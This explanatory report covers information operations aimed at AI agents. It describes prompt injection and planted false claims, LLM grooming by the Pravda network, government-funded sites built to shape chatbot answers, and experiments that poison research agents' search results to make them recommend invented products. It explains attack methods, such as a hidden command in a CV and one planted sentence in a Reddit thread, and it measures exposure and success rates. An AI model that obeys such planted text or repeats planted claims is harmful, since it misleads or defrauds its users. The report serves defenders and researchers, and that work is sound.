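# Detecting and Responding to Information Operations Aimed at AI Agents

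## What an information operation against an AI agent is

An information operation is an organised effort to shape what an audience believes or does. Here the audience is an AI agent, which is a language model that searches, reads, remembers and acts over several steps to complete a task. The organisers write web pages, edit wikis, post forum comments or upload files for the agent to read, to get it to repeat a claim, favour a company or act on something false. This material is called planted content. The ultimate target is usually the agent's users, who may see only an answer based on that content.

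The idea that an information operation could target a machine is older than language models. American military doctrine in 2006 already covered "adversarial human and automated decision making", as Military.com reported in *It's All Info Ops To Me* (2006). A later definition, in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*, mentions adversaries' decision making without specifying "human" or "automated". Researchers who study social media use the term "information operation" more narrowly. *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (2025), for instance, uses it to mean campaigns to manipulate public opinion on social media.

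### Operations that use AI and operations aimed at it

An information operation against an AI agent tries to mislead the model that reads its material, and its organisers need not use AI themselves. Much of the work on AI and influence instead concerns the use of AI to persuade people. *IO Factory* (2026) simulates AI-run campaigns, with civilians as the measured audience. *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts, probably from China, that OpenAI banned. Their operators used the model as a tool to target people. *InfoOps Bench* (2026) tests how far operators could co-opt 17 models from 8 providers for such work.

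One campaign can both use AI and target it. The Soufan Center (2026), a security research group, describes AI-written falsehoods that their makers sometimes optimise so that language models will treat them as authoritative. This is commonly called LLM grooming, which means publishing material in bulk to get it into the training data or search results of language models. EU DisinfoLab describes the pro-Russian Pravda network as an apparent case. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2025) asks in a commentary whether Russia is really succeeding or whether the public is "in the middle of a moral panic". A campaign counts as an operation because of what its organisers are trying to do, whether or not it works, and many operations may achieve nothing.

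### False claims, commands, mistakes and marketing

Planted content can work as a claim or as a command. In prompt injection, it works as a command because a model treats text in outside material as an instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (2026) points out that the source of this text has no legitimate authority to direct the system. The Record gives the example of a job applicant who hides a sentence in a CV telling the screening system to approve it. The system may carry out the sentence instead of reading it as part of the document. If the applicant invents a degree instead, the planted content is a false claim, and the system reaches the wrong answer even though it reads the CV as it should.

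Prompt injection is possible because language models receive data and instructions in the same channel. The US standards institute NIST (2025) traces many weaknesses of language model applications to this design. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, goes further and calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", meaning a program that an outsider can trick into misusing its powers. False claims can mislead an agent even without this flaw, because an agent that separated instructions from data perfectly would still have to work out whether the data were true.

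Defences against commands therefore do not work against claims. Rai (2026), in *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines*, trained a small model to read a user's question together with the retrieved text and flag instructions that do not fit the question. On Rai's own test set, it caught 99.4% of the malicious cases and flagged 2.6% of the harmless ones. On PoisonedRAG, a benchmark built from fluent invented facts, it caught almost nothing. Rai's detector is small and learned from synthetic examples, but any tool that looks only for instructions would also miss these invented facts, because they contain no instructions.

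In *SIREN (Luring LLMs onto the Rocks)*, Caville, Kayser and colleagues (2026) compared planted claims with planted commands by editing one web page at a time while giving two Claude models the same set of sources in the same order. The claims generally changed the models' recommendations more than the commands did, though the difference depended on the model. Some content falls between claims and commands. *Voluntary Servitude* (2026) concerns safety-related text that contains no command but still leads an agent to select the attacker's target.

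Many wrong answers involve no operation against the agent. Google's AI Overviews once recommended glue in pizza sauce after surfacing an 11-year-old Reddit joke, which nobody had planned, as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov recount in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content* (2026). A writer in Lawfare describes a harder case, in which propaganda written for people spreads so widely that it appears in search results and chatbots repeat it. That is an information operation, but its target is people, not the chatbot. In *AI Agent Traps*, Franklin, Tomašev and colleagues (2026) want the law to make a similar distinction between content that an agent merely misunderstands and content that someone built to misdirect it.

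Marketing is the hardest related activity to distinguish from an information operation. Generative engine optimisation means writing or arranging web content so that AI systems will retrieve and cite it, and firms already pay for it. A restaurant that sets out its menu and opening hours so that a chatbot can find them is advertising, but an owner who posts invented praise under strangers' names is running an information operation as defined here. The difference is whether the content is true and whether its source is disclosed, and the wording alone may not reveal either. Suspicious text is therefore grounds to investigate, but it does not establish who wrote it or why.

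### One question on its way through an agent

A defender can divide an application's work by where outsiders can write. This is more useful for defense than the eight stages, from the user's prompt to the delivered answer, that Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) use in *LLM-enabled Applications Require System-Level Threat Monitoring*. For example, Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov asked Co-STORM, an open research agent, for the best Mexican restaurants near Austin, and it recommended real ones. The researchers then added one sentence to the agent's copy of a search result, leaving the live web untouched, and the agent recommended a restaurant that does not exist, citing a Reddit thread.

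The model learned about Austin from its training data, before anyone asked. Developers collect this text from a wide range of public sources, so anything published on the web may end up in it. NIST also describes a more direct method of tampering with the data. Some training sets are lists of web addresses, and an attacker may be able to buy some of the listed domains and replace their content. Governments also influence the training data. *InfoOps Bench* cites a study in *Nature* by Waight and colleagues, who found that models rate governments more favourably when asked in the language of a country with tight media control. What a model learns from such material generally stays for the life of the model. To remove it exactly, developers must retrain from scratch or from an earlier checkpoint. Approximate methods adjust the model's parameters instead.

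The agent turns the question into several web searches, whose wording varies from run to run. Many of the results are user-generated content, pages that the public can write or edit. Anyone can comment on a subreddit, and the comment lasts until a moderator removes it or the search engine stops returning the thread; the pizza joke had lasted 11 years.

During retrieval, the system fetches outside documents and gives the model the best few, the "top k". In many companies, these documents come from a private collection rather than the web. Fewer people can write to such a collection, but Franklin and colleagues point out that an attacker may upload a file to a shared wiki or document store that the agent indexes automatically. The file can then turn up in answers until someone removes it.

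A few planted documents can be enough, because the model reads so few. *Consistency Is the Attack Surface* (Li, Guo and Xu, 2026) planted three passages for each question and gave the model five passages to read. The five included at least one planted passage in 94.1% of cases and all three, a majority, in 52.9%. The set-up favoured the attacker somewhat, since the planted passages skipped the first of two filters.

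The chosen passages then enter the context, all the text the model works from when it writes: the developer's instructions, the user's question, the documents and the output of any tools. Anyone who wrote any of this text has added to the context. The context normally lasts only as long as the task, but during the task an agent feeds its own intermediate results back in as new input, so a false statement from an early search can return later in the agent's own words.

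Some agents also keep notes between sessions. Outsiders usually cannot open these notes, but the agent writes them partly from what it has read, so planted content can get in. In one trace from *MemoryDojo* (2026), an instruction that entered memory in the first session was still reaching the agent before the twentieth. The invented restaurant could come back as a saved recommendation long after a moderator had cleaned up the thread.

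The agent finishes by giving an answer or taking an action, such as booking a table. Outsiders cannot write to this stage directly, but this is where mistakes cause harm. NIST warns that applications may build commands from a model's output and run them without human supervision. An operator can correct an answer but may not be able to reverse a payment.

### The six classes of "AI Agent Traps"

Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind offer the broadest classification of these attacks. They define "traps" as content engineered to misdirect or exploit a visiting agent, and list possible motives including covert product endorsement, theft of private data and state misinformation. They sort traps by the part of the agent under attack rather than by whether the content informs or commands the agent, but in most cases their descriptions make clear which it does.

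| Class | Target | Method | Information or hijacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content injection | Perception | Hides commands where software reads them and people do not look | Hijacking |
| Semantic manipulation | Reasoning | Fills sources with slanted or authoritative-sounding language | Mostly information |
| Cognitive state | Memory and learning | Puts false statements into document collections or memory, or corrupts the examples an agent learns from | Mostly information |
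| Behavioural control | Action | Gives explicit commands, for example to send out private data | Hijacking |
| Systemic | Many agents at once | Sets off chain reactions, or fakes a crowd of independent voices | Both |
| Human-in-the-loop | The human overseer | Uses the agent's output to mislead or wear down the person who approves its work | Both |

This report is mainly about semantic manipulation, cognitive state traps, and the systemic traps that rely on forged reports or fake identities. These categories are not clear-cut, because semantic manipulation includes harmful instructions presented as a training exercise, and the item that *MemoryDojo* traced through memory was a command.

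The evidence for the classes is also uneven. Franklin wrote in a post on X, quoted by The Decoder, that "every type of trap has documented proof-of-concept attacks", but the paper presents the systemic and human-in-the-loop classes as more theoretical, and attacks on the overseer as largely unexplored. The paper is the better guide, because much of its support for those two classes comes from older work on financial markets and navigation apps, or from single incidents.

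### How an agent differs from a human reader

An agent reads far more than a person would. OpenAI says its Deep Research product draws on hundreds of online sources for one report. An agent may also read parts of a page that a browser never displays. Rai cites a survey of 1.2 billion web addresses in which Khodayari and colleagues confirmed about 15,300 prompt injections. They found roughly 70% of them in these hidden parts, where a human moderator viewing the page would not see them.

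An agent gets fewer of the cues that people use to judge a source. Someone who opens a Reddit thread can see the votes, the mocking replies and perhaps the age of the account. An agent may receive only a short snippet from the search results, and without the rest of the thread, a joke looks like advice. People can be fooled too, and Franklin and colleagues cite studies in which models fall for the same framing effects as humans. Much of the difference in how easily they are fooled comes from how much context they see.

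A single error also spreads further through an AI agent. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov found that editing one page can affect the answers to a group of related questions, whoever asks them. The Soufan Center reports that ChatGPT had about 900 million weekly users in early 2026, which indicates the possible audience, not the number of people misled. Those users have less information for judging a claim than readers of the original page do, because, as Caville and colleagues note, a claim from one website with a stake in the matter may look like the model's own judgement.

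### Counting exposures, successes and false alarms

Exposure is the event that planted content is retrieved and reaches the model. Suppose that an agent answers 100 questions, that a planted page reaches the model in 40 of them, and that 20 answers then name the attacker's product. The exposure rate is 40%. The attack success rate, the share of cases in which the system gives the answer the attacker wanted, is 20% over all questions but 50% over the exposed ones. Provided that the attack never succeeds without exposure, the two are linked:

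success over all cases = exposure rate × success among exposed cases

Li and colleagues report that attacks on a system with no defence succeeded in 57.6% of exposed cases. Because 94.1% of cases were exposed, that is about 54% of all cases. On the open web, where the planted page may rarely surface, the same 57.6% could amount to a very small share of all cases. Rai instead uses "attack success rate" to mean the share of malicious texts that the detector fails to flag. Rai's detector caught 99.4% of them, which leaves a rate of 0.6%, but this rate does not measure whether the missed texts changed any answer.

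The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that a detector flags. If it flags 26 of 1,000 harmless pages, the rate is 2.6%. A high catch rate means little without this number. Rai also tested Prompt-Guard-86M, a detector from Meta, which caught 90% of the malicious cases and flagged 69% of the harmless ones.

Both figures depend on where the operator sets the alarm, but AUROC does not. It is the chance that a detector scores a random attacked case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. If two attacked cases score 0.9 and 0.4, and two harmless ones score 0.6 and 0.2, the attacked case scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Li and colleagues scored how tightly the retrieved passages cluster around a question, using seven different embeddings (lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text). The AUROC ranged from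 0.657 to 0.740. Even with the best embedding, a harmless case would outscore an attacked one about a quarter of the time.

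## Campaigns on public record

Researchers and journalists who study real campaigns seldom have the counts needed to calculate an exposure rate or an attack success rate. They have contracts, web pages, crawl archives and chatbots' answers to a few questions. This material can prove intent, meaning that the organisers wanted AI systems to read their content, and, separately, effect, meaning that an AI system gave a different answer because of that content. The best proof of intent is the organisers' own words. Most known cases have far more proof of one than of the other.

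### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of websites that repost pro-Kremlin material in many languages. VIGINUM, the French government's service for countering foreign digital interference, exposed it in February 2024. Its report *Portal Kombat* (2024) counted 193 sites on the same infrastructure. The 147 oldest, some dating from 2013, carried mostly local news for Russian and Ukrainian towns. After Russia invaded Ukraine, the operators added 41 sites for Russian speakers there, and in 2023 they added five "pravda" sites for Western countries. Their software copied posts from Telegram channels, Russian news agencies and official websites, and machine-translated some of them. The operators wrote nothing original. The five sites for Western countries published 152,464 articles in under three months.

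The five sites had few readers, averaging about 31,000 visits each in November 2023. But they ranked well in searches on narrow topical questions, which VIGINUM saw as one of several ways to reach a wide public.

A year later the American Sunlight Project, a US research group, concluded instead that the operators were most likely writing for machines, and called this LLM grooming. Its report, *A Pro-Russia Content Network Foreshadows the Automated Future of Info Ops* (2025), is also the source of the best-known figure about the network, more than 3.6 million articles a year. This is an estimate from a few days in early 2025, though people often quote it as a count for 2024. The researchers picked ten of the network's 97 sites at random, counted the articles on each over 48 hours, and extrapolated the average of 213.4 to all the sites for a full year.

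The estimate is rough because one Serbian-language site supplied 1,112 of the 2,134 articles in the sample, so a different ten sites could have given a very different total. The American Sunlight Project expects the true number to be higher, because the sample missed some of the busiest sites. The site aimed at the United States, for example, published 3,474 articles in 48 hours, more than the ten sampled sites combined.

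One reason to think the sites were meant for machines is that they serve people badly. They had no search box, scrolling often failed, and pictures overlapped. Machine translation left errors such as "BRIKS" for BRICS. The American site drew 955 visits in December 2024, lasting 29 seconds on average, and the median Telegram channel had eight subscribers. The researchers saw no attempt to attract more readers to the existing sites, but the operators kept adding new sites and English versions of the same articles at new addresses. These copies do little for human readers but give crawlers more pages to collect. The researchers also note that the first Pravda domain dates from February 2023, about three months after the release of ChatGPT.

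All of this evidence is circumstantial. The American Sunlight Project itself offers two other explanations, either of which could be true alongside LLM grooming. The operators may want to saturate the web so that people and secondary sources such as Wikipedia find their material. They may also want people to see the same claim in several places, because repetition makes a claim more believable. Bad design and low traffic would also fit a cheap automated operation that failed to find readers. The date is weak evidence, since similar sites on the same infrastructure go back to 2013. It is also unclear whether mass copying would work on a model, because AI companies generally do not disclose how much duplicate text they remove before training.

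The likely operator of the sites is TigerWeb, an IT firm in Crimea whose owner has links to the Russian-backed government there. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) and the Finnish company CheckFirst traced the sites to the firm, as DFRLab reported in *Russia's so-called "Pravda" network expands worldwide* (2025). In a follow-up to its first report, VIGINUM (2024) noted that TigerWeb advertised its skill in "elevating sites to the top of Google or Yandex". The firm does not appear to have replied in public.

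Pravda's material has reached sources that AI systems read. In December 2023, VIGINUM caught an editor of a day-old Wikipedia article adding two links to Pravda's French site. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) documents further citations in Wikipedia, in the user-written Community Notes on X and in chatbot answers.

It is less clear whether models have also learned from the network. DFRLab, in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use as training data. The archive held 37 articles from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. Even the later figure is a tiny share, since each monthly crawl covers roughly 2 billion pages.

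DFRLab then tested whether Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base had memorised propaganda, by giving it the first sentence of an article and checking whether it produced the rest. The model's training data ends in December 2023, before most Pravda articles existed, so the test could not show whether Pravda had affected models. The model completed, almost word for word, a 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT about American biological laboratories in Ukraine, which Common Crawl had archived at least 17 times. But it reproduced nothing from the main site of Doppelgänger, another Russian operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of that site's pages. Developers filter the data before training, so a page in the archive may never reach a model. DFRLab nevertheless predicts that the Pravda pages "will almost certainly skew" future answers, a stronger claim than its results support.

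### Brad Parscale's websites for Israel

In 2025 the Israeli government hired Clock Tower X, the firm of Brad Parscale, who managed Donald Trump's 2020 campaign. Axios reported in *Trump alum helps Israel mount AI influence campaign* (April 2026) that his team had built nine websites to improve how AI systems portray Israel. A month earlier, the Washington Examiner had counted 11 in *Israel funds front websites in attempt to push ChatGPT*. The sites have separate identities, including two fact-checking services, a law blog and a site about Israeli technology, and each carries a notice that Clock Tower X runs it on behalf of the State of Israel. The team has published hundreds of posts. One casts doubt on the Israeli military's killing of Hind Rajab, a five-year-old Palestinian girl, according to Drop Site News' *Israel Is Paying Millions to Train AI Chatbots* (2026).

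This case has the most direct proof of intent. The Foreign Agents Registration Act (FARA) requires people who do political or publicity work in the United States for a foreign government to register with the Justice Department and file their contracts. In its contract, Clock Tower X promises "websites and content to deliver GPT framing results on GPT conversations". Parscale confirmed to the Washington Examiner that he was using the sites to influence search engines and chatbots. Axios reported that his team built a simulated AI platform to test whether it would pick up their pages. Most of the sites get only a few hundred human visitors a month.

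The price is harder to establish. Drop Site News puts the contract at $46.5 million. In a June 2026 filing, Clock Tower X disclosed payments of $4.5 million a month from April to October, a total of $31.5 million, under the heading "Digital Advertising". It said the payments were for a nationwide campaign against antisemitism. The firm also sends text messages and buys advertising, and its contract requires at least 50 million advertising impressions a month, so the total does not show how much Israel spends on chatbots.

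Tests of the campaign's effect have produced conflicting results. The Washington Examiner could not get ChatGPT, Gemini or Claude to cite any of the sites. Axios asked ChatGPT a question using wording from one of the sites, and the answer cited none of them. Parscale's team told Axios that it was seeing success but declined to provide data. By July, Drop Site News was reporting that the campaign worked, citing disinformation experts who had reviewed its analysis of chatbot answers and training data. When Drop Site asked one chatbot whether closer military cooperation with Israel would benefit the United States, the chatbot answered "Yes" and gave a Parscale site as its top source, according to Democracy Now!'s *Trump's Former Campaign Manager Working to Influence How AI Chatbots Talk* (2026).

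The sites may have become more influential between spring and summer, but the testers also asked different questions, and Anthropic told the Washington Examiner that Claude's search results can vary from one moment to the next. The "Yes" proves exposure to the site, but to prove that the site caused the answer, someone would have to ask the same question with that site removed from the search results, much as Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov compared answers with and without one added sentence.

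Parscale rejects the description "foreign influence campaign". He told the Washington Examiner that his filings disclose everything and that his team corrects false claims by Iran. Parscale's firm invests in Market Brew, the company that did the technical work. Market Brew's founder, Scott Stouffer, told Axios that nobody can persuade an AI system directly, and that the aim is to make facts "eligible" for retrieval. Israel's foreign ministry did not respond to Axios.

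### The Hanover Institute for Public Policy

The Hanover Institute looks like an American think tank, with data reports, footnotes and a generic name. Piro, a New York media company, set it up for LaPam, the Israeli government's advertising agency, under a contract with the German arm of the advertising group Havas. The institute published at least 100 unsigned reports in just over a week from August 6, 2026, according to Responsible Statecraft's *Israel creates fake think tank in likely attempt to dupe AI chatbots* (2026). Many of the reports' titles are questions that someone might type into a chatbot, such as "Is There a Policy of Starvation in Gaza?"

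Other signs point to a machine audience. 404 Media's *Israel Is Running a Synthetic Think Tank to Influence AI Search Results* found that the site has an llms.txt file, which makes a website easier for language models to read. Piro sells a service called "AI Story Optimization", and its co-founder Daniel Rosenberg has promoted it on LinkedIn as a way to get AI systems to tell a client's story. Res, the start-up that built and runs the site, has said it helps companies improve how AI answers represent them, according to Calcalist's *Israel is trying to shape what AI chatbots say about Gaza* (2026).

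Piro's contract is less explicit about AI than Parscale's. Calcalist, relaying the original story in Politico, reports that the official documents state the aim of feeding AI systems. Responsible Statecraft found no such statement in Piro's agreement, and The Jerusalem Post (2026) found that Piro had listed its intended audience as the "General Public". The inference that the site is meant to feed AI systems is still strong, but it rests on what Piro sells and how the site is built.

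The reports are not all false or all favorable to Israel. For *Do the Rothschilds Control the World's Banks?* (2026), the Hanover Institute for Public Policy asked ChatGPT 20 questions about the conspiracy theory, and every answer rejected it. The institute then searched Reddit, where 56% of 135 relevant posts affirmed the theory and 8% corrected it. Another report calls foreign funding of universities a weak explanation for antisemitic incidents, although Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, has promoted that explanation. Other reports are closer to the Israeli government's position. One disputes a UNICEF figure on the destruction of Gaza's infrastructure, and many cite the Israeli military and foreign ministry as sources. A fact-checker who tested a few reports for false statements might find none and still miss the slant in the institute's choice of questions and sources.

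Chatbots began using the material within weeks. Politico found ChatGPT and Perplexity citing the institute on Gaza, anti-Zionism and antisemitism. The Jerusalem Post asked several chatbots whether the Israeli military is the most moral army. Perplexity relied heavily on Hanover, while Claude and Gemini did not cite it and Grok used no sources. The question is nearly the title of a Hanover report, so it was more likely to retrieve Hanover's pages than most users' wording would be. The test shows that chatbots can draw on these pages, but not how often they do or whether the pages change their answers.

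Piro's two disclosed work orders total $1 million, with $900,000 for a "Digital Storytelling Pilot" and $100,000 for a "Fact-Based Content Initiative". The Jerusalem Post cautions that the filings do not show that Israel paid the full amount, or that all of it was for Hanover. Rosenberg told Politico that Piro puts "accurate, sourced facts into the public record" and counters misinformation about Israel. The institute defends the missing bylines on its website, saying that readers should judge the sources, not the author, and that the subject attracts harassment.

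### The Talarico video

On October 20, 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video posted online falsely accused James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate, of misconduct. More than 850,000 people viewed the video, which was probably AI-generated, in a day before X suspended the account that posted it. The analysis company Graphika and other researchers connected it to Storm-1516, a Russia-linked group with a long record of fake whistleblower videos. The group had made a similar false accusation against Tim Walz, the governor of Minnesota, in the previous election cycle.

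By the next morning, Google's AI Overview, Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot were repeating the accusation, according to tests by NewsGuard, a company that tracks online falsehoods. The sources AI Overview cited did not mention the matter. Google and Microsoft did not answer NewsGuard's requests for comment.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility*, former US intelligence official Jessica Brandt attributes the case to a data void, a topic on which reliable sources are so few that poor ones dominate the search results. A new accusation creates a data void because no newspaper has yet had time to investigate it. Brandt doubts that Storm-1516 was targeting AI systems. The group may have made the video for voters and reached the chatbots by accident.

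### Fraud and protest

Non-government actors also run campaigns. In September 2026 Vigilance Security named one "Dark Sourcery". The scheme plants fake support contacts, so someone who asks an AI agent how to reach a company's help desk may end up talking to an impostor. An operator can check this kind of content more easily than a political argument, by confirming whether a telephone number belongs to the company. But the damage can follow within minutes, and an agent that contacts the fake help desk on a customer's behalf may hand over the customer's details before anyone checks.

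A group on Reddit tries to corrupt AI answers as a protest. Its members want the answers to be wrong, whatever the subject. Investigators often look for the party that gains from a false statement, but in this case they won't find one.

### How the evidence compares

The four political campaigns have left enough evidence to compare in detail.

| Campaign | Motive | Openness | Evidence that AI was the target | Evidence of effect |
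|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pravda network | Support for Russia and its war in Ukraine | Operator hidden | Inference from poor design, low traffic and mass copying | Chatbots have cited it; effect on training unknown |
| Parscale's websites | Better AI portrayal of Israel | Registered and labelled | The contract and Parscale's own words | Conflicting tests, one with a site as top source |
| Hanover Institute | Israel's case to the US public | Registered and labelled, authors unnamed | Piro's sales material and the site's design | Cited by ChatGPT and Perplexity |
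| Talarico video | Damage to a Senate candidate | Source hidden | Little or none | Three AI tools repeated an invented claim |

The Talarico video has the strongest evidence of effect, mainly because the accusation was new, but the weakest evidence of intent to reach AI. Nobody had made the accusation before October 20, so a chatbot that repeated it the next day must have got it, directly or indirectly, from the campaign. The Pravda network reposts RT and the news agency TASS, so a chatbot that repeats one of its claims may have got it from the original. Audits of how often chatbots repeat Pravda claims cannot rule this out when the answer does not cite a Pravda site. The Israeli sites make arguments that many other people also make, so an answer that favours Israel is poor evidence of the sites' influence.

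How much a campaign spends or publishes doesn't reliably predict its effect. Parscale's contract is the largest known in these cases, but two news outlets could not find any results from it. Storm-1516 had an effect with a single video on a topic that had no other search results.

### Public diplomacy or information operation?

Unlike the organisers of the Pravda network, those behind Parscale's sites and the Hanover Institute have told the US government what they are doing. Their defenders regard these campaigns as ordinary public diplomacy, the work governments do to explain themselves to foreign publics. Eran Shayovich, the Israeli foreign ministry official named as the contact for Clock Tower X, leads a project to strengthen the country's "strategic communication and public diplomacy efforts", according to his LinkedIn profile, quoted in The New Arab. Piro files every Hanover report with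 the Justice Department. The institute states that the government funds it and that it therefore does not call itself "independent, nonpartisan or neutral". Few lobbyists are as frank, and the Washington Examiner notes that some agents of foreign governments break the law by not registering at all.

Critics answer that the disclosure is a formality and the presentation is misleading. Alice Lee, an analyst at NewsGuard, called Hanover "a perfect mimicry of a typical credible American think tank". Margaret DeReus, who directs the Institute for Middle East Understanding, told 404 Media that Israel was funding a "disinformation and propaganda machine". Craig Holman, a lobbying expert at the campaign group Public Citizen, told the Washington Examiner that he had never before heard of a lobbying interest manipulating search results. Parscale's 11 sites also have separate identities, which is hard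 to explain as transparency. One government publishing under 11 names can look like 11 sources, especially to software that counts how many pages agree.

Both descriptions can be true, since a government can run an information operation openly. Registration shows that the campaign is not covert, but the Justice Department does not certify that the content is accurate. The critics' best point is that the disclosure may not reach people who use a chatbot. A visitor to the website can find the notice at the foot of the page, but a chatbot's user gets only an answer and perhaps the name of an institute. Responsible Statecraft reports that chatbots often cite Parscale's sites without identifying them as part of an Israeli campaign.

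An agent's operator can correct for a campaign on public record more easily than for a hidden one, because the filings name the funder. The agent can then name the funder when it repeats the claim, or give the source less weight. The people behind the Pravda network registered nothing, so researchers had to identify them from shared servers and page templates.

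## Finding the web pages an agent depends on

A list of known campaign sites protects an agent only if the agent reads those sites. An operator also needs a list of the pages the agent reads repeatedly, whoever runs them. Most of these pages will be harmless, but someone who changes one of them can affect many of the agent's answers.

Zhang and colleagues, who planted the invented Mexican restaurant, have a measure for this, which they call recurrence. To calculate it, an operator collects a set of questions on one topic, runs the agent on each and records every page it retrieves. Then:

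recurrence of a page = questions for which the agent retrieved it ÷ all questions in the set

Suppose an agent answers 20 questions about cancelling a broadband contract. It retrieves one Reddit thread for 13 of them, so the thread's recurrence is 0.65. A newspaper article it retrieves for only one question has a recurrence of 0.05. The pages worth watching are those with high recurrence that the public can edit. Because an agent words its searches differently each time, running each question more than once will turn up pages a single run misses.

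Recurrence measures only how often an agent retrieves a page. The agent may still ignore a page that it retrieves every time, or cut off its text before the relevant part. A high score is not suspicious in itself, since a company's official help page may well have one.

### How few pages the agents rely on

Zhang and colleagues asked three open research agents, STORM, Co-STORM and OmniThink, 176 questions on 11 topics. All three agents searched Google through the same commercial interface and wrote their reports with GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. The researchers chose topics on which people often ask forums for advice and on which manipulation could do harm, including cancelling a Comcast or Amazon subscription, antivirus software, dating apps and cryptocurrency. An agent that answers questions about tax law would probably retrieve fewer forum threads.

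| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved per question | 12.5 | 28.4 | 5.9 |
| Share that is user-generated | 16.7% | 18.7% | 23.4% |
| User-generated pages retrieved for at least two questions on a topic | 54 | 163 | 40 |
| Most questions for which one such page came up | 13 | 16 | 11 |

Reddit supplied more than half of the user-generated pages for each agent. YouTube supplied another 31% of OmniThink's. The agents read only the text on YouTube pages, such as titles and descriptions.

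The number of recurring pages depends heavily on the topic. STORM retrieved 48 recurring user-generated pages about cancelling Comcast but only one about weight-loss supplements. An operator therefore needs a separate list for each topic, and some lists may be almost empty.

A list of recurring pages made for one agent only partly fits another. Co-STORM and STORM shared 37 recurring pages, about two-thirds of Co-STORM's list but less than a quarter of STORM's. Both used the same search engine, so most of the difference must come from how each agent searches. An operator who switches agents should count the recurring pages again.

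Operators of commercial agents can often see only what the agent cited, not everything it retrieved. The researchers put the same questions to 2025 versions of two commercial products. User-generated pages made up 12.1% of Gemini Deep Research's 5,157 citations, and one YouTube video about cancelling Comcast's Xfinity service was cited 19 times. Only three of OpenAI Deep Research's 748 citations were to user-generated pages. It may avoid these pages or read them without citing them.

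The low figure does not apply to OpenAI's other products. The company Profound analysed more than 4 billion citations and found that Reddit was the most cited site across ChatGPT, Google's AI Overviews and Perplexity. Mochizuki and colleagues, whom Zhang and colleagues also cite, studied GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash as search agents and found that outsiders could easily modify between 7% and 30% of the sources these models cited.

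A watch list built from citations can leave out many of the pages an agent retrieves. OmniThink retrieved 244 user-generated pages over the whole test and cited only 81, so a list built from its citations would omit two-thirds of them. STORM cited 924 of the 935 it retrieved. The operator of a closed agent cannot tell which of these two systems the agent resembles, and should treat the cited pages as a minimum.

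### From a retrieved page to a changed answer

To find out how much a recurring page matters, Zhang and colleagues ran tests like the restaurant test on all 11 topics, again without changing anything on the live web. When a chosen page came up in the results, their software added one sentence recommending an invented product or service. Otherwise, the agent received ordinary results.

Besides exposure, they counted two other events. Citation means that the report cited the altered page, and mention means that the report named the invented product. An agent can cite a page without mentioning the product, because it may have used the page for something else. These are the results with one altered page per topic:

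| | Co-STORM | STORM | OmniThink |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exposure | 60.6% | 76.2% | 57.4% |
| Citation when exposed | 100% | 72.5% | 60.0% |
| Mention when exposed | 50.6% | 48.6% | 37.8% |
| Mention over all runs | 30.7% | 37.1% | 21.7% |

Only reports with exposure named an invented product, so the overall rate is again the exposure rate times the success rate when exposed. For Co-STORM, that is 0.606 × 0.506 = 0.307, or 30.7%. A defender who halves either factor halves the overall rate.

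The table also shows that an operator cannot reliably estimate the damage from a planted comment by counting citations. Co-STORM cited the altered page in every report for which it received the page, but named the product in only about half of those reports.

The three agents differ because they handle retrieved text differently. Co-STORM puts every search snippet into its working notes. STORM simulates conversations between experts with different perspectives, and an expert may or may not use a given snippet. OmniThink cuts the text into pieces and uses embeddings to keep the three closest in meaning to each section of the report. This removes some planted text, but it tests only relevance, so a false claim that fits the section can still pass.

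Co-STORM was the easiest to influence once it retrieved the altered page, but STORM named the invented products more often overall. STORM retrieves more than twice as many pages per question, which gave the altered page more chances to appear. In this test, the additional pages did not dilute the planted content enough to make up for the extra exposure.

Planted text also worked in longer sources. In another test, the agents received whole Reddit threads with a longer planted passage at the end. Although the passage made up less than 4% of everything they retrieved, Co-STORM named the product in 52.5% of exposed runs, STORM in 40.6% and OmniThink in 29.7%.

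The results also varied by subject. When exposed, the agents recommended an invented roadside-assistance service in 45% to 100% of runs, depending on the agent, but an invented cryptocurrency in at most 30%. The researchers guess that models are more sceptical of an unknown cryptocurrency. These percentages are rough because each topic had only a small number of exposed questions.

Defenders can cover a large share of the questions with a short watch list. Co-STORM retrieved at least one of a topic's three most frequently retrieved user-generated pages in 66% of runs, OmniThink in 79% and STORM in 88%. A person could check three pages per topic by hand, but the list would still leave out most of STORM's 163 recurring pages, any of which someone could alter.

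### The supplement test

After an early draft of the study became public, moderators of a Reddit supplements forum recognised that people were already planting content there to influence AI answers, and changed how they moderate. Zhang and colleagues then ran a larger simulation about supplements, using 460 questions adapted from posts on supplement forums. Most of the questions were about substances with little or no good evidence behind them. The researchers tried to make Co-STORM recommend a compound that does not exist.

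The planted text reached the agent for 99 questions (21.5%), and 46 reports (10% of the total) recommended the compound, a third of Co-STORM's rate in the main test. Almost all of the drop comes from lower exposure, because the text still influenced 46.5% of the reports when it reached the agent, compared with 50.6% in the main test. The supplement questions were more varied, so no single page came up for as many of them.

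In the main test, the two supplement topics had almost no exposure, so an operator who tried only questions on those topics might have concluded that the subject was safe. The 460 questions came from what people had asked. An operator can similarly draw test questions from the agent's own logs, after removing personal details.

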